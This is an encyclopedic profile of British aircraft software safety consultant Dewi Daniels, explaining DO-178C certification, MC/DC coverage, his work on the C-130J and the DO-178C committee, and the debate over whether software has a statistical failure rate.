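# Dewi Daniels: aircraft software safety consultant and DO-178C specialist

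## Daniels' career and the work of certifying aircraft software

Dewi Daniels is a British software engineer who has worked since 1990 on safety-critical aircraft software, meaning software whose faults could injure or kill people. He sat on the joint American and European committee that wrote DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities accept as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for approval. He ran the British subsidiary of the verification company Verocel for four years and is now a director of the consultancy Software Safety Limited. He also writes about accidents and the limits of statistics, mostly for the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK-based association of safety engineers.

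Companies usually keep their certification evidence confidential, and few of the people who produce it publicly debate its value. Daniels' work is of interest mainly because he does. Readers need some knowledge of what the evidence consists of to follow his arguments.

### What certification involves

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve aircraft designs, including their software. EASA's guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D*, recognises DO-178C and its European equivalent, ED-12C, as one acceptable way to gain approval. Neither agency requires manufacturers to use DO-178C, but an applicant who proposes another method must persuade the agency that it gives an equivalent level of software safety. In practice, nearly all applicants use DO-178C or ED-12C.

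DO-178C lists results that the developer has to demonstrate, called objectives, such as code that complies with its requirements. It mostly leaves the choice of method to the developer. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, a grade from A to E based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Typical system | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage |
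|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Flight controls, autopilot | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Brakes | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | Flight management system | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | Maintenance data recorder | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | In-flight entertainment | 0 | 0 | None |

The example systems come from an explainer that Andrew Longhurst, managing director of the software company Wittenstein high integrity systems, wrote for Aerospace Testing International in August 2026. They are only typical cases, because each aircraft's safety assessment sets the level. "With independence" means that someone other than an item's author has to check it. The number of objectives more than doubles from level D to level C. Level A adds only two objectives to level B, but it requires independence for many more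 objectives.

The developer first agrees on a plan with the authority, then writes requirements at two levels. High-level requirements describe what the software must do as seen from the rest of the aircraft. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code directly from them. The developer also records links, called traces, from the high-level requirements to the low-level ones and on to the code and tests. An engineer can use these traces to look for requirements that no code fulfils, or code that no requirement called for.

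Verification means checking all this by review, analysis and test. Tests have to come from the requirements. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014), Romanski, then Verocel's chief executive, warned against tools that generate tests from the structure of the code. Such tests show that the code does what it does, but not that it meets its requirements.

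Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercised. Romanski gives two reasons for measuring it. Code that no test reached may do something that no requirement mentions, and the industry needed an agreed point at which a developer could stop testing.

At level A that point is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, software might deploy the spoilers, panels on the wing that destroy lift after landing, when the pilot has armed them (A) and either the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C) bear weight. The decision is "A and (B or C)". Its three conditions allow eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

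| Test | A | B | C | Spoilers deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Only A changes between tests 1 and 2, and the outcome changes with it. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten independent conditions needs at least eleven tests this way, compared with 1,024 for exhaustive testing.

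Level B requires only that the decision come out both true and false, which tests 1 and 2 together achieve. Suppose instead that the requirement mentioned only A and B, and that C was a maintenance switch a programmer had left in the code by mistake. Tests written from the requirement would vary A and B and leave the switch off. They would all pass, and they would satisfy level B. But they would not achieve the stricter measure, MC/DC, for C, and whoever had to explain why would find that the switch can deploy the spoilers in flight.

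Longhurst's description of MC/DC as assurance that every logical path in the code works correctly is too strong. Four of the eight combinations in the spoiler example go untested, and no measurement of existing code can reveal a condition that the programmer forgot to write. Reviews and tests based on good requirements have to catch such omissions. Longhurst is more accurate in saying that, at level A, verifying the code often takes more effort than writing it.

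### From punched cards to avionics

*From the IBM 29 Card Punch to the Boeing 787 Dreamliner* (Daniels, 2017) reflects on Daniels' 35 years in software engineering, which puts his start at about 1982, and on their lessons for avionics, the electronic systems of an aircraft. It appeared in the proceedings of the SCSC's 2017 symposium in Bristol. The two machines in the title show how much the field changed over that time. The IBM 29 was a keyboard device that punched a program into cards, typically one line of code per card. The 787 is an airliner in which computers connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces.

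Daniels began working on aircraft software about eight years later, in 1990. When Verocel announced his appointment, it described him as a specialist throughout his career in high-integrity software, which has to be unusually dependable, so he seems to have applied his existing expertise to avionics rather than changed trades. He registered as a Chartered Engineer with the Engineering Council, which regulates the profession in Britain, and as a European Engineer with FEANI, a federation of European engineering associations.

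Coming to safety late in this way was normal. SCSC's *How Do I Get Into Safety?* (2021) opened a series of newsletter articles in which members of the club's steering group explained how they had entered the field. According to the introduction, safety is a second career for many engineers, who already know some technology and some industry well. Smaller projects often need only one safety engineer, so there is little room for a junior to learn beside them. Mike Parsons, who later directed the club, wrote software for hospital body scanners when nobody around him mentioned a safety standard. Graham Jolliffe was an air engineer in the Royal Navy whose superiors thought his IT experience would suit him to checking weapons software, but he soon found that the two jobs had little in common. Daniels told his own story in a later instalment, *How Do I Get Into Safety* (Hampton, Rivett and colleagues,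 2022).

Most of Daniels' generation learned the work on projects. They had neither the postgraduate courses that universities now teach in the subject nor the competency frameworks that employers now have for safety roles.

### Static analysis of the C-130J

One of those projects was the C-130J, the version of the Hercules military transport that Lockheed Martin developed in the 1990s. Daniels led one of several teams at Lloyd's Register, the British inspection and certification organisation, that carried out static analysis of the aircraft's software, which means examining a program without running it. An analyst compares the code with its design and requirements, usually with the help of tools, and records each mismatch as an anomaly.

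Two decades later, the results came up on a mailing list for system safety engineers. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) recalled that Lloyd's Register had analysed about half of the software and another company, Aerosystems, the other half. They analysed only levels A and B because analysing everything on the aircraft would have cost too much. Daniels himself analysed the worst program, which was written in C and had 500 anomalies per thousand lines of code. The design did not match the requirements, and the code did not match the design.

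The mission computer, by contrast, had four anomalies per thousand lines, the lowest rate of any program in the exercise. Its developers had used SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada that lets tools prove properties of a program mathematically. Roderick Chapman, another subscriber to the list, had also been involved. A team from Praxis, the British company behind SPARK, had joined Lockheed Martin's work on the mission computer in late 1995.

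The ratio of 125 to one compares the best program with the worst, on different subsystems, so it doesn't show that SPARK is that much better than C. The worst program's design had departed from its requirements before anybody wrote a line of C, and a better language would not have fixed that. The comparison does suggest that a team careful enough to adopt SPARK will probably have been careful about the earlier steps too.

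Daniels had raised the subject to dispute a different conclusion. Andy German, of the defence research company QinetiQ, had used the C-130J results to compare level A software with level B and judge how much MC/DC achieves. The comparison is a natural one because the C-130J came under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, which set 66 objectives at level A and 65 at level B, and the one extra objective was MC/DC. If level A code had no fewer defects than level B code, MC/DC, the most expensive form of testing in the industry, would seem to achieve very little.

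Daniels said the analysis was flawed because the code had not yet been through its tests. The schedule was tight, and the analysts had received the software early and made their findings before MC/DC could have had any effect. Chapman asked whether this was true of all the code or only the parts Daniels had seen. Daniels answered that some of the software might have completed the full DO-178B process, but that most of it had not.

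This is one engineer's memory of events long past, but he did some of the analysis and knew what the other teams were doing. His objection requires only that most of the programs were untested. He also mentioned that Praxis typically left fewer than one defect per thousand lines in software it had developed by a similar process. Many anomalies turn out to be harmless, so the four anomalies and the one defect are not strictly comparable, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if the mission computer had not yet been tested.

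The episode illustrates why a count of faults in certified software means little unless the reader knows at what stage they were counted.

### Verocel Limited

Verocel, which started in Westford, Massachusetts, in 1999, already had subsidiaries in Poland and Germany when it set up a British one, Verocel Limited, in Trowbridge in the west of England, with Daniels as managing director. Companies House's *Company Overview for VEROCEL LIMITED (07407595)* dates his directorship from 14 October 2010 to 31 December 2014. He was the only director on the register until 11 December 2014, when Romanski and Jim Chelini, the parent company's chief operating officer, joined the board. When the subsidiary opened, all three men sat on the committee preparing DO-178C, so the company's managers were helping to write the guidance that its clients would have to satisfy.

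Verocel is an independent verification company. A client, such as a maker of cockpit displays, builds the product, and Verocel supplies some or all of the evidence about its software. Its services included reviewing the client's plans and standards, writing requirements and tests, measuring structural coverage, and handling the certification paperwork. The British subsidiary was to sell these services to railway, medical and process-industry firms as well as aerospace firms.

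DO-178C does not require a client to hire an outside company for any of this work. A colleague can satisfy an objective that requires independence, provided that the colleague did not write the item under review. The reasons to hire a specialist are practical. Level A software needs a great many tests and reviews, the need for people to do them rises and falls with each project, and a company that does only this work knows what the auditors will ask.

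Romanski's July 2014 interview in Electronic Design, from Daniels' last year with the company, gives a fair idea of the method the subsidiary sold. Much of it grew out of audits. A designated engineering representative, an engineer who checks compliance on the FAA's behalf, would pick a high-level requirement and ask how the low-level ones beneath it added up to the same behaviour. The answer was often complicated, because a high-level requirement may need several low-level ones, each of which may serve several high-level requirements. Verocel therefore treated each link as a document with an identifier, a version and a review status. Where the connection was not obvious, an engineer attached a written explanation so that the auditor did not have to ask for one. When a requirement changed, the links showed which other items needed to be checked again.

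Romanski insisted that tests run on the complete program, and his slogan was "What flies is what is tested." Some coverage tools extract a single function and run it in an artificial environment. He argued that this is adequate for testing the function itself but doesn't show how functions affect one another through the data they share. Verocel tested each function inside the finished program, even when the test concerned only that function.

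For level A, the company measured coverage on the machine code, the instructions that the processor executes, rather than on the source code that the programmer wrote. A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, sometimes inserts instructions of its own, for instance to make the program run faster. Nobody reviewing the source code would see them. To address this risk, DO-178C adds a second objective at level A, besides MC/DC, that level B does not have, which is to verify any code that the developer cannot trace back to the source. When Verocel's tool flagged an instruction that no test had reached, an engineer had to work out whether a requirement was incomplete, a test was missing, or the programmer or the compiler had added something. The tool locked the results, so the engineer could add a note to them but not alter them.

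Romanski held that only tests written from low-level requirements should count towards coverage, which is stricter than DO-178C. He was objecting to a sales pitch in which, he said, some companies tell clients to measure coverage while the system is starting up, which may cover half of the code before anybody has tested anything. His objection is sound, because running code does not verify it. But DO-178C lets a developer count a test of the integrated software towards coverage if the test verifies a requirement, without repeating it at a lower level. Romanski was also promoting his own company's tools, which may have biased his view of rival methods.

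### Software Safety Limited

Software Safety Limited was incorporated on 15 January 2015, fifteen days after Daniels left the board of Verocel Limited. Companies House's *Company Overview for SOFTWARE SAFETY LIMITED (09390590)* gives that date, describes the business as information technology consultancy, and listed the company as active in 2025. The entry doesn't name a founder, but Daniels was signing himself as a director by 2019, and the dates suggest that he went straight from one company to the other.

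Daniels says in the biography beneath a 2022 newsletter article that he specialises in both developing and verifying "safety-critical and other kinds of high-integrity software". Verocel's business, by contrast, was mainly verification.

Daniels gives some of his advice publicly and for free. In February 2025 a subscriber to the system safety mailing list asked for a textbook that explained level A software. Peter Bernard Ladkin, a system safety specialist who writes often for the SCSC, could not name one but thought Daniels might. Daniels (2025) recommended *Developing Safety-Critical Software* by Leanna Rierson as the best book he had read on DO-178C. Rierson had been the FAA's chief scientific and technical adviser on airborne software and, like Daniels, had served on the committee that wrote the document. Daniels also continues to write, and the SCSC's *citation index* lists an article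 by him from May 2026 on whether software upsets are really "a cosmic mystery".

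## The committee that wrote DO-178C and Daniels' account of its work

Daniels helped write DO-178C as a member of SC-205/WG-71, a joint committee of two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. The committee first met in March 2005 and finished in November 2011. It had to update DO-178B, which most of the industry believed was already working.

### Why DO-178B needed revision

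RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982, a revision in 1985 and DO-178B, a complete rewrite, in December 1992. DO-178B was meant to suit any technology, but it was written for the development practice of its time. Tom Ferrell, a certification consultant who had helped to draft the new committee's terms of reference, described in *Perspectives* (2008) how much that practice had changed. In 1992 many avionics programmers still used Ada, and projects went from requirements to design to code in sequence. By 2008 Ada was "largely a distant memory", aircraft systems were highly integrated, and developers routinely built software from models with the help of complex tools.

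DO-178B allowed alternative methods but gave little guidance on how to justify one to the authority. An earlier committee had answered common questions in a companion document, DO-248B. Pothon (2012) explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that this document contained only clarifications and added no guidance that an applicant could use to show compliance. Meanwhile, the authorities had been issuing their own papers and orders, which the industry wanted combined in one agreed text. RTCA and EUROCAE approved the new committee in December 2004.

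### How the committee worked

Under its terms of reference, the committee was to produce revised documents, new guidance on particular techniques and a written rationale for every objective. A set of directives required it to keep the guidance based on objectives, independent of any technology and compatible with DO-178B, and to consider the cost to applicants. The revision was to proceed "without raising the bar" because the sponsors thought DO-178B had struck the right balance between effort and confidence.

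One directive originally required members to minimise changes to the existing text. After many procedural discussions, they replaced it with one that allowed whatever changes current practice required. Some had wanted much larger changes. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, early discussions covered whether to require a safety case, a structured argument that a particular product is safe. The consensus was to change as little as necessary and to make certification neither harder nor easier.

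Subgroups drafted the technical material, and the whole committee voted on it in plenary meetings. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) lists 25 members of the formal methods subgroup. They came from aircraft manufacturers, equipment suppliers, tool companies, universities, NASA, and the American and European authorities. The subgroup had one chair from each side of the Atlantic.

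The committee did not always reach consensus easily. Squair (2018), in *Collected stopgap measures*, describes a sketch titled "consensus" at the front of the published guidance. It shows delegates voting in a lecture theatre, with about half of the hands raised.

The plenary was sometimes overruled too. It repeatedly voted to merge DO-178 with DO-278, a sister document from 2002 that covered ground-based software such as air traffic management. Ferrell wrote that RTCA's programme management committee overruled the plenary at the urging of SC-205's own chair. The FAA's representatives argued that ground suppliers were less mature and might not be able to meet the stricter airborne objectives. Ferrell thought the opposite, that less mature suppliers ought to face stricter rules. Pothon attributes the decision to some companies' fear of side effects on projects already using DO-278. Both explanations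 may be true, and in either case the management committee gave more weight to suppliers' difficulties than to the plenary's votes.

Aviation Today's *DO-178C* (2012) reported a different complaint, that software tool vendors had too much influence, especially over the guidance on modelling. The FAA had few coding experts of its own, and one participant "did not see FAA exercise a lot of control". The critics were mostly anonymous and may have competed with the vendors they criticised. But the vendors did have money at stake, because the guidance determines how much manual work a tool can save.

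The original plan was to finish in 2008. RTCA published DO-178C on 13 December 2011, three years late.

### Daniels' part

Verocel's announcement of his appointment described Daniels as an active member of the committee. The speaker biography for his 2013 talk *Certification in Civil Aviation* names him as a member of the DO-178C Editorial Committee. It also lists the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787 among his projects, so he had also used the guidance himself.

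It is unclear which technical subgroup, if any, Daniels joined. Joyce's list for the formal methods subgroup, which covers roughly 2006 to 2009, includes Nick Tudor, who later became his co-author, but not Daniels. His editorial role suggests that he worked on the wording of the documents rather than on one technique.

Daniels began writing about the committee before it had finished its work. He presented *Are we there yet?* (Daniels, 2011), "A Practitioner's View", at the SCSC's symposium in Southampton in February 2011, ten months before DO-178C was published. *Thoughts from the DO-178C committee* (Daniels, 2011), presented at a system safety conference in Birmingham that September, described the committee's organisation and voting rules. It also compared the committee's process with the one that had produced Defence Standard 00-55, the British Ministry of Defence's standard for safety-related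 software.

The comparison led him to ask whether a safety standard should rest on evidence, set objectives or prescribe methods, and whether it should describe what its writers aspire to or what the industry already agrees on. He also considered team size. A large team can consider every point of view, while a small one is more likely to produce a coherent document. These were practical questions in Britain, where the ministry was reconsidering its standard for system safety. SC-205/WG-71 had chosen objectives, consensus and a large team, and its delays and procedural disputes show some of the drawbacks.

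After DO-178C was published, Daniels turned to explaining it. *Certification in Civil Aviation* (Daniels, 2012), one of a planned set of papers on certification in different industries, describes how airliner designers address system safety. *DO-178C – a Perspective* (Daniels, Tudor and Hannan, 2014) covers the reasons for the revision, the resulting documents, and the Forum on Aeronautical Software, which continued the work after the committee finished. Daniels was a member of the forum by 2013.

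### What changed

The committee produced seven documents.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Airborne software | Revised |
| DO-278A | Ground-based software, such as air traffic management | Revised |
| DO-248C | Common questions, discussion papers and rationale | Revised |
| DO-330 | Qualification of software tools | New |
| DO-331 | Model-based development | New supplement |
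| DO-332 | Object-oriented code | New supplement |
| DO-333 | Formal methods | New supplement |

The core text changed relatively little. The number of objectives rose by five at levels A and C and by four at level B, and fell by two at level D. Several of the additions are what Pothon calls hidden objectives, which the text of DO-178B already required but its summary tables left out. One is the level A check on machine code that a developer cannot trace to source code. Other additions are new, such as the requirement to verify parameter data items, which are files of settings that alter the software's behaviour without changing its code.

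Other edits corrected mistakes. Under DO-178B, developers were to ensure that breaches of partitioning "are prevented or isolated". Partitioning separates programs on the same computer so that one cannot interfere with another. The committee deleted "or isolated" because it made breaches sound acceptable. It also told developers to examine compiler warnings. Some confusion remained, and one passage still treats "compiling, linking and loading data" as both an input and an output of the same process.

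The guidance on tools needed more than corrections. DO-178B demanded far more evidence for tools that could introduce an error, such as code generators, than for tools that could only fail to detect one. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains that this scheme was weak because a checking tool matters more if the developer uses its results to justify skipping some other check. DO-178C introduced an intermediate category for such tools. The detailed guidance went into DO-330, a free-standing document that the car, space and medical industries could also use.

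A supplement adds, changes or removes objectives for one technique. DO-331 is the supplement for models, such as diagrams from which a tool generates code. Many objectives depend on a clear difference between high-level requirements, low-level requirements and code, and models tend to blur that difference. Developers can also check a model by running it in simulation, and EASA later tightened the conditions for doing so. An applicant has to identify each review objective that simulation will satisfy and justify in detail how it will do so.

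DO-332 is the supplement for object-oriented code, in which the same call may run different functions depending on the type of object, so a reviewer can't always tell from the call what will run. In *Position Paper*, Daniels (2011) told a conference of Ada specialists that DO-178C was "good news for Ada". Squair, who had used the finished documents, found DO-332 unhelpful.

### What a proof can replace

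The formal methods supplement, DO-333, is the best example of how the committee fitted a new technique into the existing scheme. A formal method is a mathematical analysis of a mathematically precise model. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, whereas testing samples a program's behaviour. DO-178B mentioned formal methods as a possible alternative, but many of its objectives explicitly required tests. Airbus did get certification credit for proofs on the A380, though persuading the authorities was apparently not easy.

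Under DO-333, analysis can replace some of the tests that compare the finished program with its requirements. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus used "unit proof" instead of testing individual functions on parts of the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract, which states what must be true before a function runs and what the function then guarantees. Another step produces the C code, and a tool tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract for all permitted inputs. Unit proof can also cover robustness, which is how the code behaves under abnormal inputs.

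Airbus still tested the integrated software, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware. The subgroup had never intended to abolish testing. In their 2010 paper *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, Brown, Delseny and colleagues wrote that testing would always remain mandatory and would be the main way to verify the executable program.

A developer who replaces tests with proofs must ensure that the analysis is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The formal model must also be conservative, so that anything true of the model is true of the real system. Joyce gives the example of a power controller in which inputs x and y each turn the power on and z turns it off. If an engineer simplifies the model by leaving out y, the model implies that the power stays off after z until the next x. A technician who relied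 on this could be electrocuted, because y can also turn the power on.

Most proofs concern source code, but the aircraft runs machine code, so the developer has to show that the compiler preserved the proven properties. Military Embedded Systems describes one way to gain confidence in this for SPARK programs. The developer runs the integration tests with the contracts enabled as executable checks, runs them again with the contracts off, and compares the outputs.

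Structural coverage poses a harder problem, because a proof does not exercise code in the way a test does. DO-333 substitutes four activities:

- Show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, and justify every assumption they make.
- Show that the requirements are complete, with an output specified for every input condition.
- Show that the code contains no unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs.
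- Find code that no requirement called for, by review or by analysis other than formal analysis.

The spoiler code from the previous section, with its leftover maintenance switch, shows why proof alone is not enough. A tool can prove that the code meets a requirement to deploy the spoilers when the pilot has armed them and the left wheels bear weight. The completeness check would show that no requirement covers the case where the left wheels bear no weight. The dependency check would find that the output depends on a switch that appears in no requirement.

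Joyce had doubts about how well this would work in practice. He said it was unclear what evidence of soundness an authority should accept, and that some in the subgroup saw no practical way to find unintended functions with existing tools. Without a way to find them, a developer might have to do almost as much testing as before. The subgroup also concluded that a developer could establish coverage of a component by proof or by test, but not yet by a mixture of the two.

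The industrial results are encouraging but narrow. Airbus found that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers could easily repeat the proofs after a change. Dassault replaced manual analysis, rather than tests, with formal analysis to check a few hundred robustness properties in the flight control software of its Falcon jets. Preparing the formal analysis took about a person-month, as long as analysing one release manually, so the company saved no effort on the first release and about a person-month on each later one. Moy and Ledinot's co-authors included an Airbus specialist, and their employers had developed or adopted these methods, so the article is not an independent comparison.

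### How regulators recognise it today

American and European regulators formally recognised the new documents in 2013. EASA's current text dates from 2017 and matches the FAA's as closely as practicable. It recognises DO-178C together with DO-330 and the three supplements. An applicant who uses a technique covered by a supplement should apply that supplement together with DO-178C.

A company may still use its DO-178B processes for new software if those processes have no known deficiencies, have already produced software of the same or a higher level for a certified product, and do not change significantly. It cannot then claim that the software satisfies DO-178C. A company that is setting up new processes should use DO-178C.

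### The record in service

DO-178C kept most of DO-178B's approach, so the older document's record is relevant to the newer one. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had ascribed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure. He called this "a comforting and surprising result". But nobody had published data showing why DO-178B worked, so he worried that a company trying to cut costs might drop an objective that had been preventing accidents.

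The record depends heavily on what counts as a software failure. Daniels cites the 1993 accident at Warsaw, in which a Lufthansa A320 overran the runway, two people died and the aircraft was destroyed. The accident does not count against the record because the software did what its requirements specified, although those requirements were unsafe in the circumstances. Moy and Ledinot make the more careful claim that no fatalities had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements. Daniels was writing before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight control software acted on false readings from a single sensor. Anyone who repeats his statement today has to explain how they classify those crashes.

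Even on the narrow definition, it is hard to know how much credit DO-178B deserves. Many of the 22,000 jets were designed before it existed. Rushby also pointed to the industry's long experience, its thorough accident investigations and aircraft manufacturers' close supervision of their suppliers. He feared that outsourcing was weakening some of these protections. Daniels added that pilots may have been compensating for software faults. When a unit that supplied air and motion data failed on a Boeing 777 in 2005, the crew disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

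Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to level D. A second team would verify the same software to level C and then do the additional work for levels B and A. Comparing the defects found with the effort spent would give some idea of what each level achieves.

The experiment would be better than no data, but differences between the two teams could distort the comparison of level D with level C. It would also start from finished code, so it would show little about whether DO-178B helps people write the right requirements, where most of the incidents began. In the same paper, Daniels quoted Andy German's comparison of levels A and B on the C-130J, without the objection he raised to it in 2019.

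### The missing argument

DO-178B's critics complained about the lack of data, but their more basic complaint was that the standard listed objectives without explaining why meeting them would make software safe. Rushby gave MC/DC as an example. The obvious purpose of this measure is to ensure thorough testing. But because the tests must come from the requirements, it also forces developers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no test can reach. Someone who proposed a substitute that only ensured thorough testing could lose the other two benefits without noticing.

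The committee was supposed to address this by writing down the reasons for each objective at the start, which might have settled some of its own arguments. According to Pothon, the text came too late for that and appeared in DO-248C instead.

C. Michael Holloway of NASA, who had been a member of the formal methods subgroup, tried to write out the argument implicit in DO-178C through Explicate '78, a project the FAA and NASA agreed on in 2012. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) presents the argument as an assurance case, in which each conclusion rests on stated premises and a warrant, the reason why those premises are enough.

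For level D, the main conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This rests on the premises that the high-level requirements correctly refine the system's requirements for the software and that the executable program satisfies the high-level requirements. A separate argument about planning, configuration management, quality assurance and similar processes gives grounds for trusting the evidence. The higher levels add premises and more independent checking.

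This answers part of the criticism. DO-178C does contain an argument, mainly about correctness. It becomes an argument about safety only if we assume that a separate process has identified the hazards and produced valid system requirements. Software can therefore meet every objective and still do something dangerous, as at Warsaw.

The project also confirmed part of the criticism. Holloway and Graydon had decided not to invent reasons for the documents' requirements, and in many places the documents gave none. At level D, for instance, the high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements and be accurate, consistent and traceable. Neither DO-178C nor DO-248C explains why that is sufficient, so the warrant only states that it is. DO-178C also does not define "accurate", so they had to assume that an agreed definition existed elsewhere.

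## The dispute over whether software has a failure rate

Engineers assessing an airliner have to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean a probability of about 10^-9, or one in a billion, per hour of flight. For mechanical parts, they can use data to work towards that figure. Metal corrodes and cracks, and no two castings are quite alike, so a large population of parts fails at a measurable rate. Software doesn't wear out. It fails when an input triggers a design mistake, and it fails again whenever exactly the same circumstances recur.

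*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) addresses whether a program can nevertheless have a failure rate. Nick Tudor works for D-RisQ, which makes formal verification tools. The paper appeared in the launch issue of the SCSC's online journal and drew a critical letter, a critical paper and much argument on the system safety mailing list.

Daniels and Tudor had a practical worry. RTCA and EUROCAE had told a new joint committee to write guidance on commercial software, open-source software and service history, meaning the record of a product already in use. A supplier might then offer years of trouble-free operation in place of development evidence. Their argument against this has five steps:

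- The usual statistical models treat running a program like tossing a coin, with the same chance of success every time.
- For most programs the chance is not the same every time, because it depends on what the program has already done and on its surroundings.
- Even where the assumption holds, nobody can collect enough hours to support a very low failure rate.
- Running several independently written programs together doesn't reliably solve the problem.
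- Certification should therefore rest on how developers build and verify software, preferably with mathematical proof, and nearly 30 years of safe flying show that this is sufficient.

### DO-178C and IEC 61508

DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so a manufacturer that has done all the work for level A may not enter 10^-9 for the software in its safety assessment. It also offers no guidance on methods that predict reliability from "developmental metrics", such as the structure of the code or the rate at which developers find defects, because these methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

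Daniels and Tudor read this as a rejection of statistical techniques in general, but the wording covers only predictions based on how a team developed the software. The passages they quote do not mention long failure-free tests, which are a different kind of evidence.

By contrast, IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, recommends statistical testing. An annex lists how many failure-free hours or demands would qualify existing software for each of four safety integrity levels. The annex is only informative, but some companies treat it as a procedure to follow.

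### Random inputs to a fixed program

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out the opposing model. Bev Littlewood, of City, University of London, had worked on software reliability since the 1970s. He and Ladkin wrote the paper because they thought the annex was sparse and sometimes misleading.

They agree that software fails systematically. If a program keeps no memory between runs, each input always gives a correct output or always gives an incorrect one. The randomness comes from which input arrives next. Suppose a program has a million equally likely inputs and mishandles three of them. If each input arrives independently of the last, every run has a three-in-a-million chance of failure, although nothing in the program is random. Statisticians call a series of such runs a Bernoulli process.

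For software that runs continuously, the equivalent model is a Poisson process with a constant failure rate λ. The chance of no failure in t hours is e^(-λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that software failing at that rate would complete it without failing only 5% of the time. Setting e^(-λt) to 0.05 gives λt = ln 20, or about 3, so the tester needs roughly 3/λ hours.

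| Failure rate to support, per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time for one copy running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^-5 | 3 × 10^5 | 34 years |
| Below 10^-7 | 3 × 10^7 | 3,420 years |
| Below 10^-9 | 3 × 10^9 | 342,000 years |

The hours can be divided among many copies of the software, but a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would still need 200 years to reach the total in the last row. Two papers published in 1993 concluded that such testing was impracticable: Butler and Finelli's *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Nobody in the later dispute thinks that testing can establish a failure rate of 10^-9 before an aircraft enters service.

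A perfect program would need as many hours, so the calculation is not evidence that the software is bad. It is also not evidence that software has no failure rate, because it is based on the assumption that software has one. Daniels and Tudor are consistent about this and present the hours as a limitation that would remain even if the model's assumptions held.

By the same arithmetic, modest targets are much easier to demonstrate. The software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, because other protection, including a hard-wired system, backed it up. Demonstrating that takes about 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, or 4,600 at 99%. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) report in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the target with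 high confidence. In slides for a 2016 talk, Ladkin made the same distinction, listing reactor shutdown under what works and airliner flight control under what does not.

### Counters, leap days and hidden modes

Daniels and Tudor argue against the model mainly with examples in which the chance of success changes from one run to the next. They are attacking the assumption that software runs are independent, identical trials, which Salako and Zhao (2022) also noted is common in statistical models.

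In one example, a program adds one to a counter each time it runs. After 65,535 correct runs, the counter wraps round to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. A tester who had watched all the correct runs would feel confident, even though the next run was certain to fail.

In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replied that Daniels and Tudor had never defined a trial. If the system clears its memory before each trial, the counter in their example always starts at zero and earlier runs cannot affect later ones. If it doesn't, the trials are not independent and nobody should use the Bernoulli model. Ladkin's paper contains nearly the same example with a smaller counter, so the two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about how much software meets the independence condition. A reactor shutdown system meets it because it starts from a known state,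 reacts once and resets. Daniels and Tudor allow an exception for a simple interlock without memory, but say that most programs have memory.

Ladkin and Littlewood had tried to extend the model to such programs by treating everything that arrives between one reset and the next as a single long input. This works in principle, but it can make the evidence useless. They imagined a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. Each input would be everything the system received between boot-up and shutdown, and such sequences hardly ever repeat. They wrote that it was "a mystery" how the client could show that future use would match past use. Ladkin and Littlewood, two leading advocates of statistical evaluation, had therefore already rejected a case close to the one that worried Daniels and Tudor.

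Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin answered that the date is an input and that every future date lies outside the range already observed. Littlewood and Strigini called the error a textbook mistake and pointed out that Daniels and Tudor cited nobody who had made it.

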